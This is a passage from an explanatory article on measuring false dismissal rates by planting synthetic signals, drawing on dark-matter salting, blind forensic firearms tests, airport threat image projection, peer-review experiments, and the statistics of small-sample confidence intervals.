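The Large Underground Xenon experiment, LUX, used 250 kilograms of liquid xenon. A particle that hits a xenon atom produces a flash of light and frees electrons. An electric field pulls the electrons up to the surface, where they produce a second flash. The ratio of the two flashes helps show whether the particle hit a nucleus, as a WIMP or a neutron would, or an electron, as most radioactivity does.

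Akerib, Alsum and colleagues (2016), in *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure*, made their salt from calibration recordings of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and kept these recordings from the analysts. Tritium produces the wrong ratio of flashes for a WIMP, so they paired individual first and second flashes to match the ratio for a hit on a nucleus. Each fake event was therefore an artificial pairing of real flashes. Someone outside the collaboration kept the list of the fake events' times until the analysts had settled their cuts and formally asked for it.

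After removing the salt, the analysts noticed two groups of events that could not have come from the liquid. In one group, a single light sensor at the edge of the detector had collected about 80% of the first flash. The analysts added two cuts to remove these groups, although they already knew the events were not salt. Salting is supposed to prevent such late decisions, but the analysts have a good defence because they tuned both cuts only on calibration data and each cut keeps more than 99% of good signals.

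#### CDMSlite

CDMSlite searched for light WIMPs with a germanium crystal cooled to about a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero. In *Search for low-mass dark matter with CDMSlite using a profile likelihood fit*, Agnese, Aralis and colleagues (2018) describe in unusual detail how they salted the data with artificial events. The analysts knew the method in advance, but not the randomly chosen settings.

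The organisers chose a number of fake events between 280 and 840. They picked random times during the run and selected the nearest suitable real event to each. For each event, they drew an energy from a distribution roughly like that of WIMPs and found a calibration event of nearly the same energy. A pulse in this detector has a fast part, which depends on where the particle hit, and a slow part, which depends on its energy. The organisers copied the sizes of both parts from the calibration event, scaled them to the chosen energy and added them to noise recorded during the run. Because they copied real events, the fakes had realistic positions in the crystal and the organisers didn't have to model them. They then replaced the real event's pulse with the fake one and left the time stamp and trigger record unchanged.

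There turned out to be 393 fakes. The cuts removed 73% of them, leaving 105 in the signal region alongside 401 real events. Physicists accept that the cuts will remove some good events, especially near the edge of the crystal and at the lowest energies, where noise is hardest to exclude, and they allow for that loss when they calculate their results. Calling the 73% a false dismissal rate would therefore be misleading. It could describe the cuts, if they are treated as the critic, but not the people, who never judged events individually.

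These experiments therefore use salting to protect against bias, not to measure it. The most extreme case is CUORE, which looks for a rare radioactive decay in tellurium. According to *End-to-End Data Analysis Methods for the CUORE Experiment* (2025), its physicists swap a random 10 to 12.5% of events between a known peak in the energy spectrum and the energy where the decay would appear. This creates a fake peak large enough to hide any real one. The analysts know that the peak contains fake events, so it does not have to pass for a real signal.

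#### LUX-ZEPLIN

LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), the successor to LUX, has seven tonnes of xenon in its central chamber. *New constraints on cosmic ray-boosted dark matter from the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment* (2025) lists salting among the new features of the run that began in March 2023. In *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure*, Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues (2024) removed the salt and found no sign of WIMPs in the first year of that run.

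The most recent salt count is in *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues, 2025), which used data up to April 2025. The team made the fakes by joining first flashes from tritium to second flashes from a neutron source. Some imitated heavy WIMPs. Others, added only in the last 59% of the data, imitated solar neutrinos, which produce nearly the same signal as a light WIMP. The organisers set the rate so that there was a 90% chance of between zero and three fakes surviving all the cuts. When the organisers revealed the salt, the analysts learned that one fake had fallen within the relevant energy range and the inner part of the xenon, and had passed the remaining cuts.

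One successful test is reassuring, but it is very weak evidence of how often the cuts lose a real signal. The organisers could hardly have used many more fakes, because the final sample contained only 19 events. CDMSlite could hide 105 fakes among 401 real events, but that many would have been obvious in such a small sample.

A rare event also has to withstand much closer inspection. In September 2026 LZ (2026) announced a single event that looks like a hit on a nucleus with an energy of about 248 kiloelectronvolts. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *LZ Sees Surprising Result in Search for Dark Matter* (2026) quotes a physicist as saying that competing backgrounds in that region are very low. Physicists will examine this event individually, with tests that nobody would run on each of the 401 events in CDMSlite. A fake that passes a set of fixed cuts could easily fail those tests, so organisers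 who want to test critics on single, striking anomalies need better fakes than ordinary salt.

### Checking fidelity before the test

The organisers should begin by listing every test the critic could run, including the slow and expensive ones. The planted signals in ADMX would have seemed excellent to an organiser who checked only the first four rows of the table. For each test, the organisers write down what a genuine effect would do and what the planted signal will do. If the two differ, they can rebuild the signal or ask for a verdict before the critic runs that test. They could also forbid the test, but they would then be measuring a critic with fewer tools than usual.

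They then compare planted signals with genuine cases on every test in the list, using calibration events or the best available simulations where no genuine cases exist. For CDMSlite, a volunteer who was an experienced analyst inspected several plots of the data with and without the salt highlighted. When problems came up, the team fixed them and restarted the salting process. The volunteer then took no part in the analysis. Any experiment would have the resources to do this, but its success depends on which plots the volunteer thinks to make.

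Plots of one property at a time can also miss impossible combinations. In a xenon detector, electrons spread out as they drift upwards, so a hit deep in the liquid should produce a wider second flash than a hit near the surface. An organiser who joins flashes from two different events has to match their depths. Otherwise, each flash will look normal on its own, but a critic could notice that the second is too wide or too narrow for the combined event's apparent depth.

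#### Training a classifier to find the fakes

A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, can search for such combinations. The organisers train it on some of the planted and genuine cases, then have it score the rest according to how likely each is to be planted. A standard measure of its success is the probability that a randomly chosen planted signal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine case:

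$$A = P(s_{\text{planted}} > s_{\text{genuine}}).$$

If the classifier is only guessing, $A$ is about 0.5, and if it can always tell them apart, $A$ is 1. With few cases, $A$ can be far from 0.5 by luck. For $n_p$ planted and $n_g$ genuine cases in the scored group, the standard deviation of $A$ under pure guessing is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_p + n_g + 1}{12\, n_p n_g}}.$$

With 50 of each, $\sigma$ is 0.058, so a guessing classifier would usually score between 0.39 and 0.61. A classifier that detects a real but moderate difference could also score in that range. With 500 of each, the range narrows to 0.46 to 0.54. Organisers who intend to plant only a handful of signals should generate several hundred more just for this check.

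Agnese and colleagues trained classifiers to separate noise from simulated good pulses, and could have used the same programs to compare their salt with calibration events. If $A$ is well above 0.5, the organisers should find out which feature distinguishes the fakes from real events and correct it, unless the critic cannot see that feature.

A score near 0.5 is weaker evidence if the classifier lacks some of the data the critic will have, because it can find differences only in the data it receives. It is also weaker if the genuine cases come from the same simulation as the planted signals, because both will contain the same mistakes. LIGO's team would have found nothing wrong with the Big Dog by comparing it with other signals from the same outdated software.

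#### Looking for leaks

Even a perfect imitation is useless if the critic can identify it from other information in the data. CDMSlite's data format numbers events consecutively, so the organisers replaced real events instead of adding extra ones, which would have needed new numbers. But each replacement kept the original's time stamp, which can also reveal it. The detector's cooling machine ran in cycles of about 0.8 seconds and caused bursts of noise early in each cycle. If the organisers had replaced these noise events, the planted events would have clustered at the same point in the cycle, and one of the later cuts used that timing to recognise noise. The organisers avoided most of this problem by replacing only events above a minimum energy.

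Equipment logs can also reveal an injection. ADMX's control software checks for a scheduled injection in every cycle of about two minutes. If analysts could read the results of these checks, they could identify an injection without testing the candidate. Fong and colleagues identified GW070605 as an injection from the recorded commands sent to LIGO's mirrors. Organisers can keep such records where the critic cannot read them. They can also run the injection equipment at times when it injects nothing, so that its activity does not reveal a real injection.

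Human habits, such as choosing round numbers, can give a planted signal away. In the 2025 paper, ADMX eliminated eight synthetic signals by switching off the injections, and six of them were at exact multiples of 10 kilohertz. The paper gives frequencies to the nearest 100 hertz, so a real axion signal would have about a one in a hundred chance of being at such a multiple. A critic would have good reason to be suspicious of a signal at a round frequency, because electronics often produce interference there. In the 2021 search, all seven of the signals that the physicists also picked up with an outside antenna were at multiples of 10 megahertz. The ninth synthetic signal in the 2025 paper, which survived until the second-mode test, was not at a round frequency.

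To look for leaks that nobody has thought of, the organisers can test whether a colleague or a classifier can identify the planted cases from the logs, time stamps, file sizes and listed frequencies, without the signals themselves. If either does clearly better than guessing, a critic could too, and the organisers should fix the leak before they plant anything.

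## Planted cases given to forensic examiners, security screeners and peer reviewers

In physics experiments, programs and fixed rules handled most of the planted signals, so people judged few of them. Crime laboratories, airports and scientific journals are better places to test human judgement, because a person has to assess the planted bullet, image of a weapon or manuscript.

### Blind tests in Houston's crime laboratory

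Forensic examiners regularly take proficiency tests, but they usually know that they are being tested. The magazine Undark (2026) reports that studies of firearms examiners have consistently found low error rates, and that critics distrust these results because the examiners volunteered. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead hides mock cases among real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre introduced these tests in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and latent prints (fingerprints left on objects). In each section, the organisers studied how real evidence arrived and made samples to match.

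A firearms examiner looks at two bullets, or two cartridge cases, under a microscope and decides whether the same gun fired both. Some marks, called class characteristics, come from the gun's design, such as the number and twist of the grooves in the barrel. Others, called individual characteristics, are unique to one gun. The examiner answers "identification" for the same gun, "elimination" for different guns, and "inconclusive" if the marks aren't enough to decide.

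To make the mock evidence, the organisers fired guns that the police were about to destroy, guns that belonged to staff, and guns from the centre's reference collection. The guns due for destruction were better for this purpose because an examiner might recognise one from the collection. The organisers packaged everything as the police would and marked bullets with ultraviolet ink, invisible to the examiners, to record which gun had fired each one. Some bullets had no ink or lost it during the examination, and the organisers had to exclude 12 comparisons because nobody could determine the right answer.

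*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 mock cases involving 11 examiners between December 2015 and June 2021. A pair from the same gun is like a planted signal because there is a real connection to find, so eliminating it would be a false dismissal. Identifying a pair from different guns as a match would be a false acceptance, like accepting a planted artifact.

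| | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 386 | 143 |
| Right answer | 267 | 37 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 119 | 106 |
| Error rate if inconclusive counts as correct | 0% | 0% |
| Error rate if inconclusive counts as wrong | 31% | 74% |
| Error rate if inconclusives are left out | 0% (0 of 267) | 0% (0 of 37) |

The paper's figure for inconclusive answers is 40.3%, but the total includes 29 fragments and other items unsuitable for comparison. Without them, the examiners gave inconclusive answers on 225 of 529 pairs, or 42.5%.

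These verdicts are the laboratory's more than any individual examiner's, because a second examiner checked every comparison, normally after seeing the first one's conclusion, and the two had to agree on an answer. The 529 pairs are also not independent tests, because one bullet could appear in several comparisons.

### How to count "inconclusive"

Neuman and colleagues do not consider an inconclusive answer an error. They compare it to the detection limit in toxicology, below which a laboratory can't measure a drug, and argue that examiners who had to choose between identification and elimination would make mistakes. In one mock case, two examiners compared a pair of bullets from the same gun, and only one of them found an identification. Because the bullets were stretched and distorted, the examiners settled on "inconclusive", and the manager of the firearms section later agreed that this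 was appropriate.

If inconclusive answers count as correct, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to all 529 pairs would also have an error rate of zero. Counting them as wrong would penalize examiners for admitting that they can't tell anything from a damaged bullet. Leaving them out makes no difference in Houston, where there were no wrong answers, but it would make the error rate much higher if there were any. Suppose the examiners had wrongly identified one of the 106 unresolved pairs from different guns. Their error rate would be 1 in 143 (0.7%) with inconclusive answers counted as correct, and 1 in 38 (2.6%) with those answers left out.

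An inconclusive answer is a failure only if the evidence could have supported a better one, and the organisers should decide whether it could before the test. In Houston, the manager inspected the mock evidence beforehand and had some idea which pairs would be inconclusive, but staff did not consistently write this down. Whether an inconclusive answer was reasonable therefore depended partly on the opinion of someone who already knew the correct answer. LIGO's physicists had the same problem when they assessed their vetoed inspiral signal after the reveal.

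Poor evidence seems not to have been the only reason for inconclusive answers. With cartridge cases, examiners left only 10 of 194 same-gun pairs (about 5%) unresolved, but 47 of 71 different-gun pairs (66%). The marks were evidently good enough for an identification in nearly every same-gun pair. Bullets were harder, and examiners left 57% of same-gun pairs and 82% of different-gun pairs unresolved.

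The laboratory's rules explain much of this gap. Elimination is easy if two guns differ in class characteristics, but if they share a class, the examiner needs marked disagreement in the individual marks and must consider whether a different brand of ammunition or a change in the gun's condition could have caused it. Neuman and colleagues write that the burden of proof is higher for an elimination than for an identification. An examiner who strongly suspects that two guns were involved may still have to answer "inconclusive".

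An answer of "inconclusive" is therefore evidence that the guns were different. Among Houston's cartridge cases, it was about 13 times as common for different guns as for the same gun, so a juror who took it to mean "could be either" would be ignoring evidence. The exact ratio depends on the mock cases, but the rules make "inconclusive" more common for different guns.

The rules also limit what we can conclude about false dismissals from the zero in the table. The examiners' procedure makes dismissal difficult, so they dismissed only 37 of the 529 pairs, all correctly. A critic whose job is to find ordinary explanations works under roughly the opposite burden, so the examiners' record is no reason to expect a similar one from it.

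The main objection to using Houston's figures elsewhere is that the organisers chose difficult cases to find the limits of the method. About half of the comparisons came from mock evidence made with two guns of the same class, and four cases used Glock pistols, which are known to mark bullets poorly. The centre warns that the rate of inconclusive answers may not match real casework. The forensic science leads at NIST, the American standards institute, sensibly recommend dealing with this by having analysts report whether they followed an approved method and how that method performed on samples similar to the evidence in the case. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* presents Houston's programme as a way to collect such statistics.

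### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports routinely plant test cases using threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe the feedback screeners receive in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. The machine displays a message confirming the planted item if the screener reports it, and a message that they missed it if they don't respond within a set time. A third message appears if the screener reports a threat in a bag with no planted item. The images differ a lot in difficulty, so a screener can do badly on a handful of them by bad luck, and Hofer and Schwaninger recommend judging individuals on aggregated data.

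*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that the recorded decisions give a detection rate, which is the share of fictional items that screeners report. The share they don't report corresponds to the total loss $L$ from the first section, because the record is the same whether a screener never saw a gun barrel or saw it and decided it was part of an umbrella.

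Screeners probably miss most of these objects because they don't notice them. They have a short time to search a crowded image, and nobody tells them where the object is or that anyone suspects it, whereas a critic of a scientific claim has already been shown the anomaly. To measure false dismissals, an airport would have to record which objects screeners had considered, for example by asking them to mark anything odd before deciding whether to stop the bag.

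*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists the visible flaws that can occur when a computer combines two images. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at a 45-degree angle above a laptop that is lying flat. Screeners who rated a representative sample for the study found such flaws in 24% of the images. Whereas a flaw in ADMX's planted signal gave physicists a good reason to reject it, a flaw in a baggage image may make the weapon easier to notice, so the screener gets credit for a detection that a real weapon might not have produced.

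### Resubmitting published papers

The best-known planted cases in peer review come from the psychologists Peters and Ceci (1982). They chose twelve published articles by researchers at prestigious departments, taken from twelve respected psychology journals. They replaced the researchers' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

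Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, which stopped three of the twelve submissions. The other nine went through normal review. The journals rejected eight of these, and 16 of the 18 reviewers recommended rejection, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

This result may not amount to a false dismissal rate of eight in nine, mainly because publication doesn't prove that a paper is sound. The second group of reviewers may have been right about the flaws, and the journals may have been wrong to accept the articles originally. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review and explains why this problem is hard to avoid. Reviewers judge whether an experiment looks plausible and rigorous without repeating it, and often only later replication and criticism establish whether it was correct. Peters and Ceci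 had no sealed register with the true answer, so they could only compare the reviewers' verdict with an earlier one by the same kind of critic.

The experiment shows that reviewers contradicted each other. When the second reviewers reported a serious flaw in an article, either they were wrong or the journal should not have published it. But the experiment does not show whether the first or second reviewers were mistaken about a given article.

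The result also doesn't show that the reviewers were prejudiced against unknown authors, which is the usual interpretation. These journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. If they had treated the nine articles like any others, they would have rejected at least eight of them 44% of the time. The result would be expected if a good article needs a fair amount of luck to get published, since these articles had to be lucky twice. To test whether the names mattered, Peters and Ceci would have needed a second set of resubmissions with equally prestigious names. Boudreau concludes from the wider evidence that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable papers than at ranking the good ones, which fits the luck explanation.

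Organisers of such tests also need to record why a journal rejected the paper. *Stress testing journals* (Cobey, Rice and colleagues, 2020) studied how often journals rejected a paper that had already been published elsewhere. A journal is right to reject such a paper if it recognises it as already published. The three articles that editors or reviewers recognised in the 1982 experiment therefore do not count as false dismissals.

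In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on the experiment, Armstrong (1982) joked that Peters and Ceci were obviously unaware of the "author's formula" for getting published, which he based on a review of research about journals. Under this formula, authors should avoid important problems, surprising results, challenges to existing beliefs and clear writing. The advice about surprising results is the part that matters for false dismissal, but resubmitting old papers can't test it, because surprising and unsurprising papers usually differ in many other ways.

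### Papers that differ only in their results

Organisers don't need to know whether a paper is sound if they write two versions of it that differ only in the conclusion. They randomly assign each reviewer one version. If the method is weak, it is equally weak in both, so a difference in how reviewers rate the method must come from the conclusion or from chance.

This design measures how much a paper's conclusion influences reviewers, which is narrower than a false dismissal rate. Suppose reviewers reject 30% of the copies with a welcome conclusion and 50% of the copies with an unwelcome one. The unwelcome conclusion has raised the rejection rate by 20 percentage points, whether or not the method is sound. If the method is sound, every rejection for bad method is a mistake, including those in the first group. If the method is hopeless, reviewers should have rejected every copy, and those who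 disliked the conclusion were right more often.

#### Mahoney's behaviourists

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) used this design on reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted using rewards to change behaviour. Other psychologists had argued that rewarding children for an activity can reduce their interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists strongly disagreed.

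Mahoney invented an experiment in which preschool children received toys for solving puzzles. The experimenters then stopped the rewards, waited six weeks and measured how many puzzles the children still did. One version of the manuscript reported that the rewarded children did the most puzzles, which supported the behaviourist view. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves on the graph, so that the rewarded children did the fewest. A third version had no results. Two more had ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as supporting the behaviourist view in one version and contradicting it in the other.

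Mahoney sent the five versions to 75 reviewers, 15 for each, and received 67 reviews. The reviewers believed the paper was intended for a book on behaviour modification. In the table, ratings run from 0 to 6, and a higher recommendation is more favourable. The last column concerns a mistake Mahoney made by accident. The manuscript stated that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible, while the results tables showed twelve children.

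| Version | Method | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |
| Ambiguous, welcome discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| Ambiguous, unwelcome discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 |

The reviewers rated the same method much lower when they disliked the results. They rated the topic's relevance about the same in both versions, so they were not marking everything down. One reviewer of the version with unwelcome results wrote that it had so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin, while a reviewer of the version with welcome results found little to criticise.

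Reviewers who saw the version without results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, which serves as a baseline. The average was almost the same, at 3.2, among reviewers who saw welcome results, but only 1.8 among those who saw unwelcome ones. The bias therefore seems to have come more from harshness towards the unwelcome paper than from generosity towards the welcome one.

The accidental mistake suggests how this happens. Ten reviewers of the unwelcome paper raised a valid objection. The same objection applied to the welcome paper, but most of its reviewers missed the problem. An editor who read only the critical reviews would have seen nothing unfair in the objection. The physicists who stop looking for bugs once their result agrees with theory also scrutinize a welcome result too little.

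This part of the evidence is fragile, however. When the results were ambiguous, reviewers noticed the mistake more often if the discussion supported their own view, the opposite of what one would expect. The groups are so small that either pattern could be partly due to chance, and the difference in the ratings of method barely reached statistical significance. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' opinions from the journal they reviewed for rather than asking them.

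The reviewers disagreed so much that a single review is weak evidence about a paper. Mahoney calculated their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.03 on the method and 0.30 on the final recommendation, while the reviewers had predicted about 0.7 for both. An organiser who gives one planted case to one human critic will therefore learn very little, even if the case is perfect.

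#### Testing both sides

Mahoney tested people with one set of beliefs, so his result could mean that reviewers reject what contradicts their beliefs, or that any reader would have disliked something about the unwelcome finding. Testing people on both sides of a dispute can separate these explanations.

MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes an experiment by Lord and colleagues (1979) in which 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it each read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. One study compared different states, and the other compared murder rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half of the students, the experimenters swapped the methods between the two findings. Both groups preferred whichever study agreed with them,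 regardless of its method, and could explain what was wrong with the other.

Koehler (1993) carried out two experiments on how prior beliefs affect people's ratings of studies. In the first, according to MacCoun, he gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of high or low quality. They rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially when those beliefs were strong. Koehler had supplied the beliefs himself, so they couldn't reflect anything participants had learned from real research.

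In the second, he tested people who already had strong opinions about telepathy. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, gives the details. Koehler sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% (about 74) and 30% (about 39) replied. They evaluated a ganzfeld experiment that was either well or badly designed and had either positive or negative results. In a ganzfeld experiment, a "receiver" cut off from ordinary sights and sounds tries to identify a picture that a "sender" is looking at elsewhere. The good and bad designs differed in such things as how the experimenters randomised the pictures and separated the sender from the receiver.

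Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. MacCoun adds that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, but according to the blog post this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). With about ten sceptics for each version, it could easily be due to chance. In their written comments, the sceptics were less critical of the good design than of the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. So there is decent evidence that sceptics are biased, but rather poor evidence that they are more biased than believers.

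Few of the people Koehler contacted replied, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest. They were also filling in a questionnaire, so nobody's paper depended on their answers, whereas Mahoney's reviewers thought they were deciding whether a real manuscript would be published.

#### A homeopathic appetite suppressant

Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) fooled real reviewers in a similar way, but changed the treatment and kept the result. They wrote a short report of a placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant. One version tested hydroxycitrate, a conventional drug, and the other tested homeopathic sulphur. Garrow edited the *European Journal of Clinical Nutrition*, so they could send the report out on the journal's headed paper, and they sent each version to half of the reviewers. Watts reported in *Times Higher Education* that they also invented an institute in Vienna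 with a plausible name. One reviewer telephoned to ask why his colleagues had received nearly the same paper with small differences, but otherwise nobody discovered the trick.

Reviewers rated the homeopathic version as significantly less important, but the two versions did not differ significantly on eight separate ratings, including method and reliability. Watts suggests that reviewers found nothing specific to criticise and followed a gut dislike.

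The importance scale began at "trivial even if true", so reviewers were supposed to rate importance regardless of whether they believed the result. On that basis the homeopathic version should have scored higher, because homeopathic remedies are often so dilute that none of the original substance remains, and a real effect on appetite would be much more surprising than another drug that works. The reviewers probably scored the paper low on importance because they didn't believe it.

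Green objected in *Biased Reviewers?* that the study had ignored whether there was any scientific reason to use the unconventional treatment for obesity, which is a good argument against calling the reviewers prejudiced. Garrow was surprised that the gap was so small, and thought that a well-conducted trial of an unconventional treatment had a good chance of publication. The editor of the journal that published the experiment complained that deceiving reviewers damages the trust editors depend on.

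*Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* later used the same idea to compare two identical abstracts, one presented as parapsychology and the other as neuroscience. Participants considered the neuroscience findings stronger, more valid and more reliable. Their ratings of the parapsychology abstract also varied with their own beliefs about such phenomena, as ratings had in Koehler's study.

### When it is rational to trust a surprising result less

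Some of this distrust is reasonable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after an experiment depend on the odds beforehand and on the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\text{not } H\mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Here $H$ is the claim and $D$ the data. Suppose a trial's result is 20 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. A reviewer who gave the conventional drug an even chance beforehand should be about 95% confident in it after seeing the result. If the same reviewer gave homeopathic sulphur one chance in a thousand, the same result should raise this to only about 2%. The reviewer can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the two treatments while giving the evidence the same weight.

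The decision also depends on the cost of each error. MacCoun gives a simple rule for the probability $p^*$ above which one should accept a claim:

$$p^* = \frac{u(FP)}{u(FN) + u(FP)},$$

where $u(FP)$ is how much one dislikes a false acceptance and $u(FN)$ how much one dislikes a false dismissal. An editor who considers a false acceptance nine times as bad should accept claims that are at least 90% likely. The drug passes and the sulphur fails.

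If the sulphur did work, the editor's verdict would still be a false dismissal. Even a perfectly rational critic can have a high false dismissal rate for surprising claims, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether the critic reasons badly or thought the claim unlikely from the start.

MacCoun argues that these considerations can excuse a different verdict but not a different reading of the same evidence. A reviewer may think a telepathy experiment is probably wrong, but should not rate its randomisation lower than the same randomisation in a memory experiment. By this standard, Mahoney's reviewers did badly, because they gave the same method ratings of 4.2 and 2.4. The reviewers of the homeopathic trial did better, because their ratings of its method did not differ significantly.

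This standard is slightly too strict. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people with different beliefs can sometimes react in opposite ways to the same data without violating Bayes' rule. A related argument applies to ratings of quality, because a surprising result can itself be evidence that something went wrong.

Suppose that 20% of studies have a flaw that a reader cannot see, and that a flawed study has a 50% chance of a positive result whether or not the claim is true. A sound study has a 90% chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If the reader initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, a positive result raises the probability of a hidden flaw only slightly, to 21%. If the reader initially gives it a one in a thousand chance, the probability rises to 71%. A reader who considers a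 positive study of the unlikely claim less reliable than an otherwise identical study of the more plausible one is therefore reasoning correctly.

The argument covers only flaws that the reader can't see, so it doesn't justify rating the visible parts of a method differently. It does give reviewers a reason to search harder for mistakes in a surprising paper, as Mahoney's reviewers seem to have done, but any mistake they find should count equally against the version with unsurprising results.

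An organiser can separate the two kinds of doubt by asking critics to judge the method before they see the results. Mahoney suggested this for journals, but warned that reviewers might still disagree about the method, or agree because they shared the same prejudice. Lord and colleagues (1985) later tested an easier remedy, asking people to consider how they would have rated a study if it had found the opposite. According to MacCoun, this eliminated the bias, while telling people to be unbiased did not.

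## Calculating the false dismissal rate

If a critic dismisses $k$ of $n$ planted signals, the obvious estimate of the false dismissal rate is $k/n$, where $n$ counts only signals that reached the critic and had no disqualifying flaw. This estimate can be far from the true rate if $n$ is small. Even with a large $n$, it can be misleading if the planted signals were easier or harder to accept than genuine effects are.

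### How many planted signals are enough

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For small numbers, statisticians often use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. If a critic dismissed $k$ signals, the lower end is the rate at which the chance of dismissing $k$ or more would be 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the chance of dismissing $k$ or fewer would be 2.5%.

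LIGO's physicists gave verdicts on only two blind injections. If the unresolved Equinox event counts as a dismissal, the false dismissal rate is 1 out of 2, or 50%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%, so the test would have ruled out almost no possible rate.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p = k/n$. For 1 out of 2, it gives an impossible range of −19% to 119%. For 0 out of 50, it gives a range of exactly zero to zero, as if 50 signals could prove that a critic never errs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows by simulation that intervals of this type fail in small tests of AI models, and recommends either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

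$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated and real test results and also chose the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes. If a critic dismisses 10 of 50 planted signals, the estimated false dismissal rate is 20%, with a Wilson interval from about 11% to 33%. The critic therefore dismisses some real effects, but 50 signals are too few to tell whether it dismisses one in nine or one in three.

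If the critic dismisses none of the 50 injected signals, the organisers can still put an upper bound on the false dismissal rate. A critic with a true rate $p$ has a probability $(1-p)^{50}$ of dismissing none, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. The organisers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%. For $n$ signals, the bound is approximately $3/n$, because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, which is 5% when $np$ is about 3.

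Abadie and colleagues used the same reasoning at 90% confidence, where the 3 becomes 2.3. Their search found no genuine bursts, so they calculated the highest rate of bursts consistent with finding none:

$$R_{90\%} = \frac{2.3}{\epsilon T}.$$

Here $T$ is the observation time and $\epsilon$ is the share of simulated signals that the search recovered. For strong bursts at lower frequencies, $\epsilon T$ was about 429 days over the whole run, which gives a limit of 2.0 bursts a year. If the search had recovered half as many signals, the limit would have been twice as high. A critic's false dismissal rate similarly affects how confidently we can conclude that there are no real anomalies when the critic has accepted none.

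Organisers can choose $n$ in advance from the error $E$ they are willing to tolerate:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

An organisation that expects a false dismissal rate of about 20% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points needs about 246 planted signals. A margin of 10 points requires only 62, while a margin of 2 points requires 1,537. Few organisations that test people will get near the higher numbers. Houston's crime laboratory, for example, completed 51 mock cases in about five and a half years.

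#### Variants of the same signal

The formulas above assume that each verdict is independent. Making more planted signals by changing the details of a few good ones violates this assumption, because a critic who dismisses one version for its general shape will probably dismiss the others too.

Suppose the organisers make ten signals in five versions each. If $m$ is the number of versions and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on versions of the same signal, the 50 verdicts are worth roughly

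$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, this is about 17, and the interval for a 20% dismissal rate widens from 11–33% to about 7–44%. If the critic always gives the same verdict on all five versions, the 50 verdicts are worth only ten. A perfect record would then show only that the rate is below 26%, not 6%.

Showing an AI critic the same signal 50 times has the same problem, and mainly measures how consistent the critic is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that the usual correction for clustered data also fails on small datasets. Making more original signals is better than correcting for having too few.

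### Why the rate depends on signal strength

The false dismissal rate also depends on how strong the planted signals are, as it did for LIGO's injections, and planting more of them does not change this. Physicists who test search programs therefore report the share of signals recovered at each strength, as a curve called the detection efficiency.

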